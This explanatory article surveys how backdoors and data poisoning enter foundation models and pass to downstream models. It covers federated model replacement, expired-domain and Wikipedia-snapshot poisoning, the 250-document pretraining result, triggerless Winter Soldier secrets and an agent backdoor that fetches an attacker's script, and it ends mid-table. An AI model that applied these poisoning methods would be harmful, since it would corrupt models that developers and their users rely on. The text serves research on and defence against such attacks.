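# How backdoors enter foundation models and pass to the models built on them

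## What a backdoor is and where an attacker can plant one

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden link between a signal in the input, called the trigger, and a behaviour that an attacker chose. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally. Unlike a model's ordinary mistakes, a backdoor is deliberate. It usually sits in the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts, where nobody can read it like a line of code.

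Foundation models are large models that developers train on broad data and reuse for many tasks. Examples include the GPT and LLaMA families of language models and the image generator Stable Diffusion. A backdoor in a single-purpose classifier harms the people who use it, but a backdoor in a foundation model can also spread to other models, because other developers download the model, train it for their own purposes or use its output to train other models.

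### A stop sign with a sticker

In the standard example, *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a detector of US traffic signs to classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign whenever it had a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note on it. They copied training photographs of stop signs, pasted the square onto the copies, relabelled them "speed limit", and trained the network on the originals and copies together, without changing its architecture. The finished detector classified 90.3% of the stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. The researchers then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence, though a single photograph is more an illustration than a measurement.

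Training on such a mixture amounts to minimising two losses at once. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models*, a review of the field, write the attacker's aim as

$$\theta_P=\arg\min_{\theta}\Big[\sum_{(x,y)\in D_c}\mathcal{L}(f(x;\theta),y)+\sum_{(x^*,t)\in D_p}\mathcal{L}(f(x^*;\theta),t)\Big]$$

where θ stands for the weights, D_c for the clean examples with their true labels y, and D_p for the poisoned examples x*, which carry the trigger and the attacker's target label t. The first sum pulls the model towards correct answers on clean inputs, the second towards the label t on triggered ones. A large network can satisfy both. In one of their traffic-sign networks Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that fired only when the sticker was present, while the sticker left the other neurons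 unaffected.

Clean accuracy, the share of correct answers on inputs without the trigger, cannot reveal a backdoor. Gu and colleagues also backdoored a classifier of handwritten digits so that a bright mark in the corner of the image made the network read each digit as the next one up. A normally trained network misread 0.50% of clean digits, and the backdoored one misread 0.48%. On 10,000 clean digits that is about 50 errors against 48, so a buyer who compared the two on accuracy would pick the backdoored network. If all 10,000 images carried the mark, the backdoored network would give the attacker's chosen answer on about 9,944 of them. A few stray triggers in the test set would not help the buyer much either. If ten of the 10,000 images carried the mark, accuracy would fall by a tenth of a percentage point. That is less than the largest gap on clean digits (0.17 points) between a normally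 trained network and the networks that Gu and colleagues had trained to turn one particular digit into another.

Average accuracy can hide a larger drop in one class. With the yellow square as the trigger, the traffic-sign detector's average accuracy on clean images fell only from 90.0% to 89.3%, but its accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9%. In a version triggered by a picture of a bomb, accuracy on those signs fell to 76.3%. A buyer who checked each class might have wondered why, though nothing about the drop suggests a sticker.

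### Attack success rate and persistence

Researchers therefore report a second number, the attack success rate (ASR): the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. For a classifier f, a trigger τ and a target label t,

$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{\#\{(x,y): y\neq t \text{ and } f(x\oplus\tau)=t\}}{\#\{(x,y): y\neq t\}}$$

where x ⊕ τ is the test input x with the trigger added. The condition y ≠ t follows the definition in *BITE* (2022), a paper on triggers in text. Without it, every item that truly belongs to the target class would count as a success against any competent model. For models that write text, Cheng and colleagues describe the ASR as a measure of how far the output matches or contains the answer the attacker fixed in advance.

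An attack success rate (ASR) means little without the same rate for an unattacked model. *Backdoor Threats from Compromised Foundation Models to Federated Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports this baseline for classifiers that sort film reviews into positive and negative. In one setting, an unattacked classifier gave the attacker's label, "negative", to 42.11% of the triggered reviews. With only two classes, every mistake on a positive review counts towards the ASR. But the classifier had 90.71% clean accuracy, so ordinary mistakes cannot explain the whole figure, and the trigger text itself must have pushed the classifier towards "negative". On a news task with four classes, the unattacked rate stayed between 0.73% and 2.26%. An ASR of 60% would therefore be weak evidence of a backdoor on the review task but strong evidence on the news task.

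Triggers that an attacker optimizes by computer raise the baseline further, since they can fool a model that has no backdoor. In *Enhancing Clean Label Backdoor Attack with Two-phase Specific Triggers* (2022), such triggers reached an attack success rate (ASR) of up to 45.65% on a clean model, compared with up to 98.98% on a backdoored one. Even a plain sticker, the yellow square, cut the accuracy of Gu and colleagues' clean detector from 90.0% to 82.0%.

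Persistence is the share of the ASR that remains after someone trains the model further on clean data. If the rate was 90% before and 45% after, half of it persisted, though here too the rate should be compared with a clean model's. Gu and colleagues tested persistence early on with a network that classified US traffic signs. Its trigger, a sticker, caused a random wrong answer, so they tracked accuracy instead of ASR. The network classified only 1.3% of triggered US signs correctly. After they retrained it on clean Swedish signs, it classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs correctly and 61.6% of triggered ones. The difference was 13.3 points, compared with 2.5 for a clean network retrained the same way, so the backdoor was much weaker but still had some effect. It partly survived because the retraining replaced the final, fully connected layers but left the convolutional layers untouched,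 and those contained the neurons that detected the sticker. When the attacker multiplied the weights leading into those neurons by 20 before the retraining, accuracy fell to 45.1% on triggered Swedish signs and to 68.3% on clean ones.

### From web page to training data: five openings

Developers of a foundation model first gather a corpus of text or images from the web that is too large for any staff to read. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) point out in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* that an outsider need only place corrupted material online and wait for crawlers to collect it. The outsider doesn't control how training proceeds or which pages survive filtering, and researchers have to find out by experiment how many poisoned documents an attack needs. The developers then use the corpus for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. An outsider can normally alter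 only the data at this stage, but a contractor who runs the training could do far more, including setting the weights by hand.

Many developers then publish the weights. Anyone can upload a backdoored model under an attractive name, or try to swap the file behind a trusted one. In 2017 Gu and colleagues examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular repository, with 39 models listed. An attacker could edit its wiki to link to another file, break into the outside server that held the weights, or alter a file in transit if the server used an unencrypted connection. A checksum (a short fingerprint of a file) would expose some of these swaps, but 22 entries had none. For one well-liked model, the published checksum did not match the download, and none of the 24 comments under it mentioned the mismatch. Gu and colleagues suspected an innocent update, but a malicious swap would have looked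 the same to the people downloading the file.

Post-training turns a pretrained language model into an assistant or agent. The training data consists of instructions with example answers and, often, human judgements about which of two answers is better. Contractors, volunteers and users write much of this data, and there is far less of it than in the web corpus, so a single contributor can account for a larger share. Li and colleagues (2023) cite earlier attacks on both kinds of data. Some added a few malicious instructions to the tuning data, and others corrupted the reward model, which scores answers during training.

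An attacker can plant a backdoor through the prompt once the model is in use. Language models can learn a task from a few examples in the prompt without any change to their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. An attacker who can write into the system prompt (the standing text that precedes every query) can include examples in which inputs with the trigger carry the wrong label, and the model then mislabels new inputs that contain the trigger. The backdoor lasts only while those examples remain in the prompt.

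A backdoor planted in a prompt can outlive the prompt if the model's output becomes training data. The compromised prompt can make the model generate examples that contain the trigger and the wrong label. If someone trains a second model on those examples, the association between the trigger and the wrong label is stored in that model's weights, and cleaning up the prompt afterwards won't remove it.

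| Weakness | What an outsider writes or replaces | Where the backdoor then sits | Who inherits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unvetted pretraining text | Web pages that crawlers collect | Weights of the foundation model | Everyone who uses or adapts the model |
| Inherited weights | A published file of weights | Weights of the downloaded model | Developers who build on it, and their users |
| Poisoned tuning data | Instructions, example answers or preference judgements | Weights of the assistant or agent | Users of that assistant or agent |
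| Obedience to examples in a prompt | Examples in a system prompt | The prompt, with the weights unchanged | Anyone who queries the model through that prompt |
| Reuse of generated data | The instructions under which a model generates examples | Weights of a second model | Everyone who starts from the second model |

### Federated averaging and the attack from the client's side

Reuse of generated data matters most where many participants start from one model, as in federated learning. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) proposed federated learning in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* for data that people would rather not send to a company, such as private photographs and typed messages. The participants, or clients, keep their data and send back only model updates. One round of the paper's method, federated averaging, works as follows.

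1. The server draws a random set of clients and sends each of them the current global model.
2. Each client trains that model on its own data for a few passes and returns the changed weights.
3. The server averages what comes back, giving more influence to clients with more data:

$$w_{t+1}=\sum_{k}\frac{n_k}{n}\,w^{k}_{t+1}$$

Here w^k is the model from client k, n_k is the number of examples that client holds, and n is the total number of examples held by the selected clients. If three clients hold 100, 300 and 600 examples and return 4.0, 2.0 and 1.0 for some weight, the weight's new value is 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.6.

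Every client has to start from the same weights, which the server hands out. When McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit classifiers that had started from different random weights, they got a bad model. When both started from the same weights, the averaged model performed better than either one. The setting is called cross-silo when a few clients all join every round, and cross-device when the server draws a few from a large pool. Client data is IID when it comes from one common distribution, and non-IID when the distribution differs from client to client, as it does on real phones.

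The older attack on such systems comes from a client. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, assume an attacker who controls one or a few participants completely: their data, their training and the weights they submit. Simply training on poisoned data does not get this attacker far, because the average dilutes one client's contribution and later rounds erase it. Their version of the averaging rule shows how to get round that:

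$$G^{t+1}=G^{t}+\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(L_i-G^{t})$$

G is the global model, L_i the model from selected participant i, m the number of participants selected, n the total number of participants and η a step size. With n = 100 and η = 1, each update is divided by 100. The attacker trains a backdoored model X and submits G + 100(X − G), where the factor of 100 cancels the division. Near convergence, the honest updates roughly cancel one another, so the new global model is close to X. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this model replacement.

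One malicious submission in one round brought accuracy on the backdoor task to almost 100%, though it declined as honest clients kept training. Even a fairly poor word-prediction backdoor lasted more than 20 rounds. A backdoor that responded to cars in front of a striped wall did better than one that responded to green cars. Only the attacker had training images with either feature, but Bagdasaryan and colleagues suspect that green cars were closer to the honest clients' own pictures, so honest updates were more likely to overwrite that backdoor. The figures for image backdoors are limited evidence because the test inputs were 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of just three photographs. In a word-prediction task with some 80,000 participants, eight attackers were enough to reach 50% backdoor accuracy by model replacement. Data poisoning needed at least fifty times as many, though the paper's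 introduction gives the number as 400 and its results section as 2.5% of participants, or about 2,000.

Many systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the combined update, so the server cannot see that one client's update is a hundred times too large. To evade servers that can inspect individual updates, Bagdasaryan and colleagues added a penalty to the attacker's training for updates that look unusual. It is less certain how far these results apply to deployed systems. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes model replacement as highly effective but less realistic than spreading poisoned updates over many rounds. It adds that a backdoor from a single client may fade under the slower method.

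### Distillation, and two meanings of "pretraining"

Averaging weights works only if all the models have the same architecture. Knowledge distillation avoids the restriction by training one model, the student, to match the outputs of another, the teacher, on a shared set of inputs. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, have the student copy the teacher's whole spread of probabilities, since the small ones carry information too: a picture of a BMW is unlikely to pass for a garbage truck, but far less likely to pass for a carrot. They bring out the small probabilities with a temperature T:

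$$q_i=\frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

where z_i is the model's raw score for class i. Scores of 5, 2 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.95, 0.05 and 0.01 at T = 1, and 0.52, 0.29 and 0.19 at T = 5.

The shared inputs need no labels, and the student can learn things they do not include. Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the digits they used for distillation, yet the student recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set after they corrected a single bias term. This result concerns an ordinary class of digit, so it does not settle whether a backdoor passes to a student that never sees the trigger. It does make it unsafe to assume that a student learns only what its training inputs contain.

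In a federated system, the server's model can be a student that learns from the clients' models. Because the clients' data is private, the server needs other inputs for this distillation, and a foundation model can generate them. Li, Wu and Wang (2024), in *Foundation Models in Federated Learning*, use such synthetic data both to prepare the models that clients start from and as the shared inputs for distillation. Bi and Li (2024), in *Securing Federated Learning against Backdoor Threats with Foundation Model Integration*, explain that poisoned synthetic data infects the global model first and reaches all the clients from there, whereas the older attack spreads from a few clients to the global model.

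For a foundation model, "pretraining" means the first, large-scale training on broad data. Papers on federated learning often use the word for training a small downstream model on synthetic examples before the first round, which is more clearly called synthetic-data initialisation. Li and colleagues (2023), for instance, used GPT-4 and the image generator Dall-E to produce 10,000 examples per dataset and "pre-trained" two much smaller models on them, DistilBERT for text and ResNet-18 for images. The attack poisoned the small models' training set and did not involve GPT-4's own pretraining. To poison the pretraining of a model like GPT-4, an attacker has to get text into the corpus.

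## Poisoned web text in pretraining data

Research on poisoning usually assumes that the attacker can already change some of the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an outsider could do that, and found two ways that require little money and no inside knowledge.

### Expired domains and timed edits

Some image datasets contain web addresses instead of the images themselves. LAION-400M lists the addresses and captions of about 400 million images, which each user downloads separately. Domain names lapse when their owners stop paying for them, and whoever buys a lapsed domain controls what its old addresses return. Carlini and colleagues calculated that, at 2023 prices, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or in a similar collection, COYO-700M. Even a new dataset is vulnerable,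 because domains can expire while it is being compiled. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day of its release 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that cost less than $1,000.

To find out whether anyone still downloads such lists, the researchers bought six lapsed domains for each of ten datasets, returned only error messages, and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the total) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The replacements made the model misclassify one chosen picture as they intended 60% of the time, which is a planted error rather than a backdoor.

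Attackers can also poison text that developers take from Wikipedia. Developers who train on Wikipedia use a snapshot of the whole encyclopedia, which is published twice a month. Volunteers revert most vandalism within minutes, but the snapshot preserves whatever an article contained when it was copied. An attacker can predict that moment fairly well and edit the article just before it. Carlini and colleagues estimated from past edits and reversions that an attacker could have got altered text into the snapshot for 6.5% of English articles. In other languages the median was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%. They made no edits themselves, and they say that blocked accounts and limits on editing speed would probably keep a real attacker below these figures.

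Both vulnerabilities have partial remedies. The maintainer of an image list can publish a checksum for every image, and the maintainers of six datasets began doing so after Carlini and colleagues warned them. But checksums also reject harmless changes. Of the 2.9 million images still online from one older dataset, only 1.1 million matched their original checksums, mostly because websites had resized or recompressed the others. Wikipedia could hold each snapshot back for a day and apply the corrections moderators make in the meantime, which would raise the share of bad edits caught from about 50% to 90%. Neither remedy works for Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages from which developers draw most of their training text, because there is no trusted copy of the web to check it against and nobody moderates it.

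### What gets past the filters

Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open training corpus, while Common Crawl supplies 97%, according to Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. But developers discard most of what crawlers collect from the open web. People who already try to spoil training data disagree about whether they will succeed. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), which follows the output of the tools they use, found 11 online threads in which people claimed that corrupted text passes developers' filters and 16 in which they expected the filters to remove it.

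Graf and colleagues estimated the odds for one kind of planted text, comments under other people's web pages. They multiplied three probabilities:

$$P(\text{include})=\underbrace{0.034}_{\text{page has comments}}\times\underbrace{0.719}_{\text{text extraction keeps them}}\times\underbrace{0.055}_{\text{page passes the filters}}\approx 0.0013$$

Researchers scanned 181,857 pages in a recent Common Crawl archive and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then replaced the comments in their stored copies with short questions and answers, averaging about 37 words, and ran the pages through the tools used for Dolma 3. Text extraction, which strips menus and other clutter from a page, kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Only 5.5% of the remaining pages then passed the filters for format, language and quality. The planted comments caused few of these losses, since only 7.2% of the pages passed with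 their original comments.

The result is a chance of about 0.13% per attempted page, although the paper's introduction gives 0.15%. Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. That comparison overstates the attack's reach, since an attacker would have to try every page in Common Crawl to poison 0.13% of it. The estimate also assumes that websites accept and keep the comments. The researchers posted only to test sites on their own machines, and they acknowledge that real sites may have bot protections that aren't visible in a stored page. The odds may also differ with other developers' filters.

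The same method showed clearly that poisoned text does not enter Common Crawl through online advertisements, because Common Crawl saves each page before its scripts load the advertisements. Developers could similarly keep out poisoned comments by removing all comments before they extract the text.

### Two hundred and fifty documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch to find out how many poisoned documents an attacker would need to get into the pretraining data. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, reported the results in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*.

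The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (weights). Each size had its own corpus of about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, so the corpora ranged from 12 billion to 260 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) had found that this ratio makes the best use of a fixed amount of computing. To vary the amount of clean data without changing the model size, the team also trained the two smallest sizes on half and twice as much text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each corpus and ran each combination three times.

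The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, the trigger and then gibberish. This behaviour is easy to check right after pretraining. Many other backdoors would be impossible to measure at that stage, because the model does not yet follow instructions or refuse harmful requests.

To put a number on gibberish, the team used perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model:

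$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})\Big)$$

Here N is the number of tokens and p(x_i | x_{<i}) is the probability of each token given those before it. If every token had a probability of 1/50, the perplexity would be 50. The team had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger and compared the average perplexities. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the average by more than 50, because the text was then noticeably damaged. This is a looser measure than an attack success rate, since an average doesn't show how many of the 300 passages the trigger worked on.

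The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but failed with 100. The threshold for this behaviour therefore lies between 100 and 250 documents, and 250 is the smallest number tested that worked.

### Number and share

Earlier experiments expressed the attacker's power as a percentage of the training data. Zhang and colleagues (2024), whose gibberish attack Souly and colleagues copied, gave the attacker 0.1%. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's 12 billion training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion. If the attack's success depended on the poisoned share of the training data, an attacker who needed 250 documents for the smallest model would need over 5,400 for the largest.

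| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share of the tokens | Documents needed to keep the share at 0.0035% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |

In every row of the table, 250 poisoned documents were enough. A larger corpus gives outsiders more places to plant text, and these results suggest that they don't need to plant more of it.

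Larger models also learn from fewer examples, which might have cancelled out the dilution. The attack worked about equally well when models of the same size were trained on half or double the clean text, which helps separate the two effects. One plausible reason is that ordinary documents don't contain the trigger, so training on them does little to weaken the link between the trigger and gibberish.

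The team checked the finding with a different behaviour, in which the trigger makes a model switch from English to German. To save money, they resumed training from published intermediate versions of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. Across mixtures with 0.1% to 5% poisoned data, the attack success rate depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had trained on so far. Introducing the poisoned data a quarter of the way through pretraining or almost at the end made no clear difference.

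The number of poisoned samples needed is "near-constant" in the sense that it hardly grows with the corpus for a given behaviour and way of training, but it varies between behaviours and training methods. In that last test, the model needed about four batches of purely poisoned text, or over 4,000 samples at 1,024 per batch. Souly and colleagues found that an attack takes more poisoned samples when they are packed densely into a few batches. They suspect that its success depends on the number of separate training updates that include some poison.

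Results from Graf and colleagues roughly fit this pattern. They planted text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroen over Renault, and measured how often the trained models preferred the favoured company. The text contained no trigger, so it was meant to create a bias rather than a backdoor. In a model with 65 million parameters, poison at 0.01% of the tokens raised the preference by 9.5 percentage points. In one with 709 million, poison at 0.001% raised it by 11.1 points. The larger model had about eleven times as much training text, so the two models trained on similar amounts of poison, about 280,000 tokens for the larger and 260,000 for the smaller. Other results fit less well. About 600,000 poisoned tokens raised the preference by 16.0 points in a 150-million-parameter model, while about 520,000 raised it by only 11.2 points in a 1.3-billion-parameter model.

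### How far the finding reaches

In its summary of the work, Anthropic limits the claim to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". Gibberish is about as simple as a planted behaviour can be, because the model only has to stop writing sensibly. Switching to German is harder, since the output must still make sense, but it is much simpler than writing subtly faulty code or taking harmful actions in a particular setting. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more documents.

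The largest model in the experiment is also far smaller than today's leading systems. Carlini and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 500 billion parameters would need about 11 trillion training tokens, some 42 times the largest corpus tested. In a corpus of that size, 250 documents would make up less than 0.000004% of the tokens. The number of poisoned documents needed did not appear to rise as the corpus grew from 12 billion to 260 billion tokens, which is a reason to expect the pattern to continue for a while. Dilution could still start to matter in larger corpora.

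The 250 poisoned documents also did not have to pass any filter. Graf and colleagues divide 250 by their own figure for the chance of inclusion, 0.13%, which implies attempts on about 190,000 web pages, and they consider that feasible with automated commenting. But the 250 documents were long and mostly nonsense, whereas the comments that passed the filters were a few dozen words of normal English. Graf and colleagues also tested a step that some developers take, in which a language model rewrites web text before training. Rewriting removed the gibberish poison, but about two-thirds of planted false claims came through with their meaning intact. The calculation therefore probably makes the gibberish attack look easier than it is. Nobody has yet measured how many ordinary-looking comments a backdoor would need.

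Further clean training weakened the German backdoor. The team poisoned Pythia in three different ways, each of which brought the ASR close to 100%, and then trained it on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The ASR fell slowly in all three cases, but at different rates. One backdoor's ASR fell faster than another's at first but was later the higher of the two. With only three cases, the researchers draw no conclusion about what makes a backdoor last. The 1,700 steps are also little more than 1% of Pythia's full pretraining run, so the test cannot establish how much of a backdoor would remain if the poison came early in pretraining and the rest of the corpus followed. In the main experiment, the team spread the poison through the whole corpus, so those models had no long stretch of clean training before the team measured them.

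Post-training is a harder test of whether a backdoor persists. Souly and colleagues approximated one part of it by training Pythia on German questions answered in English, which directly opposes the planted behaviour. The attack success rate fell almost to zero. Developers may not have such targeted examples for a backdoor they do not know about, so the result is probably optimistic for them. Graf and colleagues used more ordinary chat and safety examples. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, poison making up 0.1% of the tokens had raised the preference for the favoured company by 19.0 points, and this training reduced the increase to 2.6 points. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect. Neither experiment ran the full training sequence that produces a working agent. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) examine that sequence in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*.

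### The same question in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues also poisoned fine-tuning, a later stage of training. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open assistant model with 8 billion parameters, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. As they varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the attack success rate again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. The model continued to refuse harmful requests when the trigger was absent.

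A formula that the team fitted to these runs shows how weak the effect of dilution was:

$$\mathrm{ASR}\approx 0.86\cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

where n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples. On this curve, an ASR of 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples when n is 1,000 and about 34 when n is 100,000. A dataset a hundred times larger costs the attacker four more examples. The team warns that other formulas would fit about as well and that small changes in the data could produce a different one, so the curve is best read as a summary of these particular runs.

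GPT-3.5-turbo behaved similarly when fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. For the switch to German, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples gave an attack success rate above 80%, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Other settings mattered more than the amount of clean data. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights, and lowering it to a sixteenth of its highest setting raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

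The order of the data also made a large difference. In the Llama runs, poison worked best when it was mixed evenly through the dataset. When all of it came at the beginning, the clean examples that followed weakened the backdoor, and after 100,000 of them the ASR was close to zero. The same clean data made hardly any difference when it was mixed in with the poison. Correcting GPT-3.5-turbo with 100 German questions answered in English also removed most of its backdoor, bringing the ASR below 30%, though not to zero.

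*SilentCall* (2026) is an independent check using a more demanding behaviour, a hidden call to a software tool. It covers 161 fine-tuning runs on Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, and counts the backdoor as installed once the ASR reaches 90%. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that threshold, even when they made up as much as 49% of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data. But the backdoor took roughly ten times as many as the language switch in GPT-3.5-turbo, which suggests that harder behaviours may take more poison, although the models and success thresholds also differed. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, compared with a hundredfold in Souly and colleagues' runs, so this is a much weaker test of dilution.

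In *SilentCall*, the model learned from clean examples not to misbehave when the trigger was absent. Once poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, it misbehaved whether or not the trigger was present. An attacker who adds too much poison therefore risks exposure, and the success rate on triggered inputs would not show that risk.

### A trigger that is absent from the corpus

In all these experiments, the trigger appeared in the poisoned text, so a developer who knew or guessed it could search for it. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025; later at ICLR) showed that the trigger need not appear in the text. The method was meant to help the owner of a dataset prove that someone had trained a model on it. The owner plants a secret consisting of one random string of tokens as the prompt and another as the response. A model that gives the response to the prompt has almost certainly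 been trained on the owner's data.

Neither string appears in the dataset. Each training text changes a model's weights slightly, in a direction (the gradient) that depends on the text. Bouaziz and colleagues used a computer search to find other texts that change the weights in nearly the same direction as the secret would. A model that trains on enough of these texts learns the secret. They tested this on models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters, and poisoning less than 0.005% of the training tokens was enough. For the largest model, which trained on 10 billion tokens, that is under 500,000 tokens, about as much as the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment. The poisoning did not noticeably lower scores on standard benchmarks.

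Bouaziz and colleagues found strong evidence that the model had learned the secret, but they did not measure an attack success rate. They checked whether each token of the secret response was among the model's most likely next tokens, for instance the top 20. With a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens, a random token lands in the top 20 about 0.04% of the time, so even a few hits are very unlikely to be a coincidence. For the largest model and four secrets of five tokens each, the probability of getting the result by chance was about 10⁻⁵⁵. This shows that the model trained on the data, but not how often it would produce the whole response as its first choice, although the paper does include an example in which it did.

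Souly and colleagues conclude from this result that developers cannot rely on data filtering alone to rule out a backdoor. This is clearly right for filters that search for a known trigger or a forbidden response, because the poisoned texts contain neither. But the texts were jumbles of unrelated words, and an off-the-shelf quality classifier that Bouaziz and colleagues tested marked every one as low quality. They think further work could make the texts harder to spot. To use the method, an attacker must also know which tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) the developer uses, and must first train a language model of their own. Bouaziz and colleagues did not test whether a secret learned this way persists after post-training.

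## Pretraining poison that reaches a deployed agent

Few people use a model straight out of pretraining, so if post-training reliably removed backdoors, poisoned web text would mostly be a problem for developers. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pretrained language models from scratch on poisoned text and then turned them into chatbots with clean data. They describe this as the first test of the whole path from pretraining to chatbot. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) had already found that backdoors can survive safety training, but they planted theirs by fine-tuning a finished model, which takes more access than someone who only posts text on the web has.

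### Four planted behaviours in a chatbot

Zhang and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. In most runs, 0.1% of those tokens (100 million) were poison, formatted as conversations between a user and an assistant. They then post-trained the models on clean data in two stages: supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which teaches a model to imitate example answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches it to favour the better of two answers.

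| Planted behaviour | Trigger | Effect after SFT and DPO, with 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Up to 100% of triggered answers |
| Repeating the prompt, which may contain secrets | Yes | Above 1 billion parameters, leaked more than a handwritten attack on clean models |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable increase |
| Favouring one product, or a false fact | None | A consistent shift towards the attacker's choice |

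Producing gibberish was the most durable behaviour. It clearly persisted when the poison made up only 0.001% of the tokens, and 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%. Zhang and colleagues did not test the other behaviours below 0.1%.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues first attributed the backdoor's failure with harmful requests to safety training overwriting it. They withdrew that explanation when they published *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* at ICLR in 2025. The poisoned models could not reliably give coherent answers to harmful requests even before safety training, so there had been no working backdoor to remove. When a backdoor is missing from a finished model, only a measurement taken before post-training can show whether it was removed or never formed. For most of the behaviours, Zhang and colleagues had only sample outputs from that stage. They call an attack persistent if it has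 any measurable effect after post-training, and their results do not show how much of the original effect remained.

### From chatbot to command-line agent

A chatbot that writes gibberish is a nuisance, but an agent that acts on a backdoor can damage the machine it works on. Hu and colleagues therefore planted a command. They pretrained three models with the Qwen3 architecture, of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens of filtered web text, and then put each through a clean post-training sequence modelled on an open recipe:

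1. SFT on about 128,000 examples, half of them about using a terminal, plus some 15,000 examples of safe answers.
2. DPO on about 9,400 pairs of safer and less safe answers.
3. Reinforcement learning on 200 terminal tasks, with a reward that a program could check.

The result is a command-line agent, which takes a request in English and answers with a command for the computer to run. The backdoor makes the agent produce a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's web address. Since the attacker controls the script, they can change what the attack does long after training ends.

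Hu and colleagues tested two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of characters, which the attacker has to place where the agent will read it, for example on a web page. The other was an ordinary-looking file path containing a particular company's name, which the company's own staff might type at work. If they do, the attacker needs no contact with the machine.

Hu and colleagues measured the attack success rate (ASR) by counting outputs that contained the planted command, without running the commands. A language model checked a sample and judged that 98.5% of the commands triggered by paths and 93.7% of those triggered by the rare string would have worked if pasted into a terminal.

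### One success in 32 attempts

The headline figures are generous to the attacker. For each of about 1,000 test prompts, the agent answered 32 times, and the prompt counted as a success if at least one answer contained the command. The appendix also gives the ASR for a single attempt. If s_ij is 1 when attempt j on prompt i succeeds and 0 when it fails, and N is the number of prompts, the two measures are

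$$\mathrm{ASR}_{32}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j}\,s_{ij}\qquad\qquad \mathrm{ASR}_{1}=\frac{1}{32N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{32}s_{ij}$$

The next table gives both after all stages of post-training, with poison at 0.1% of the pretraining tokens. Each figure is the mean of three training runs, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

| Parameters | Ordinary path, any of 32 | Ordinary path, single attempt | Rare string, any of 32 | Rare string, single attempt |
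|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 0.7% (0.0–1.7) | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) | 0.1% (0.0–0.2) |
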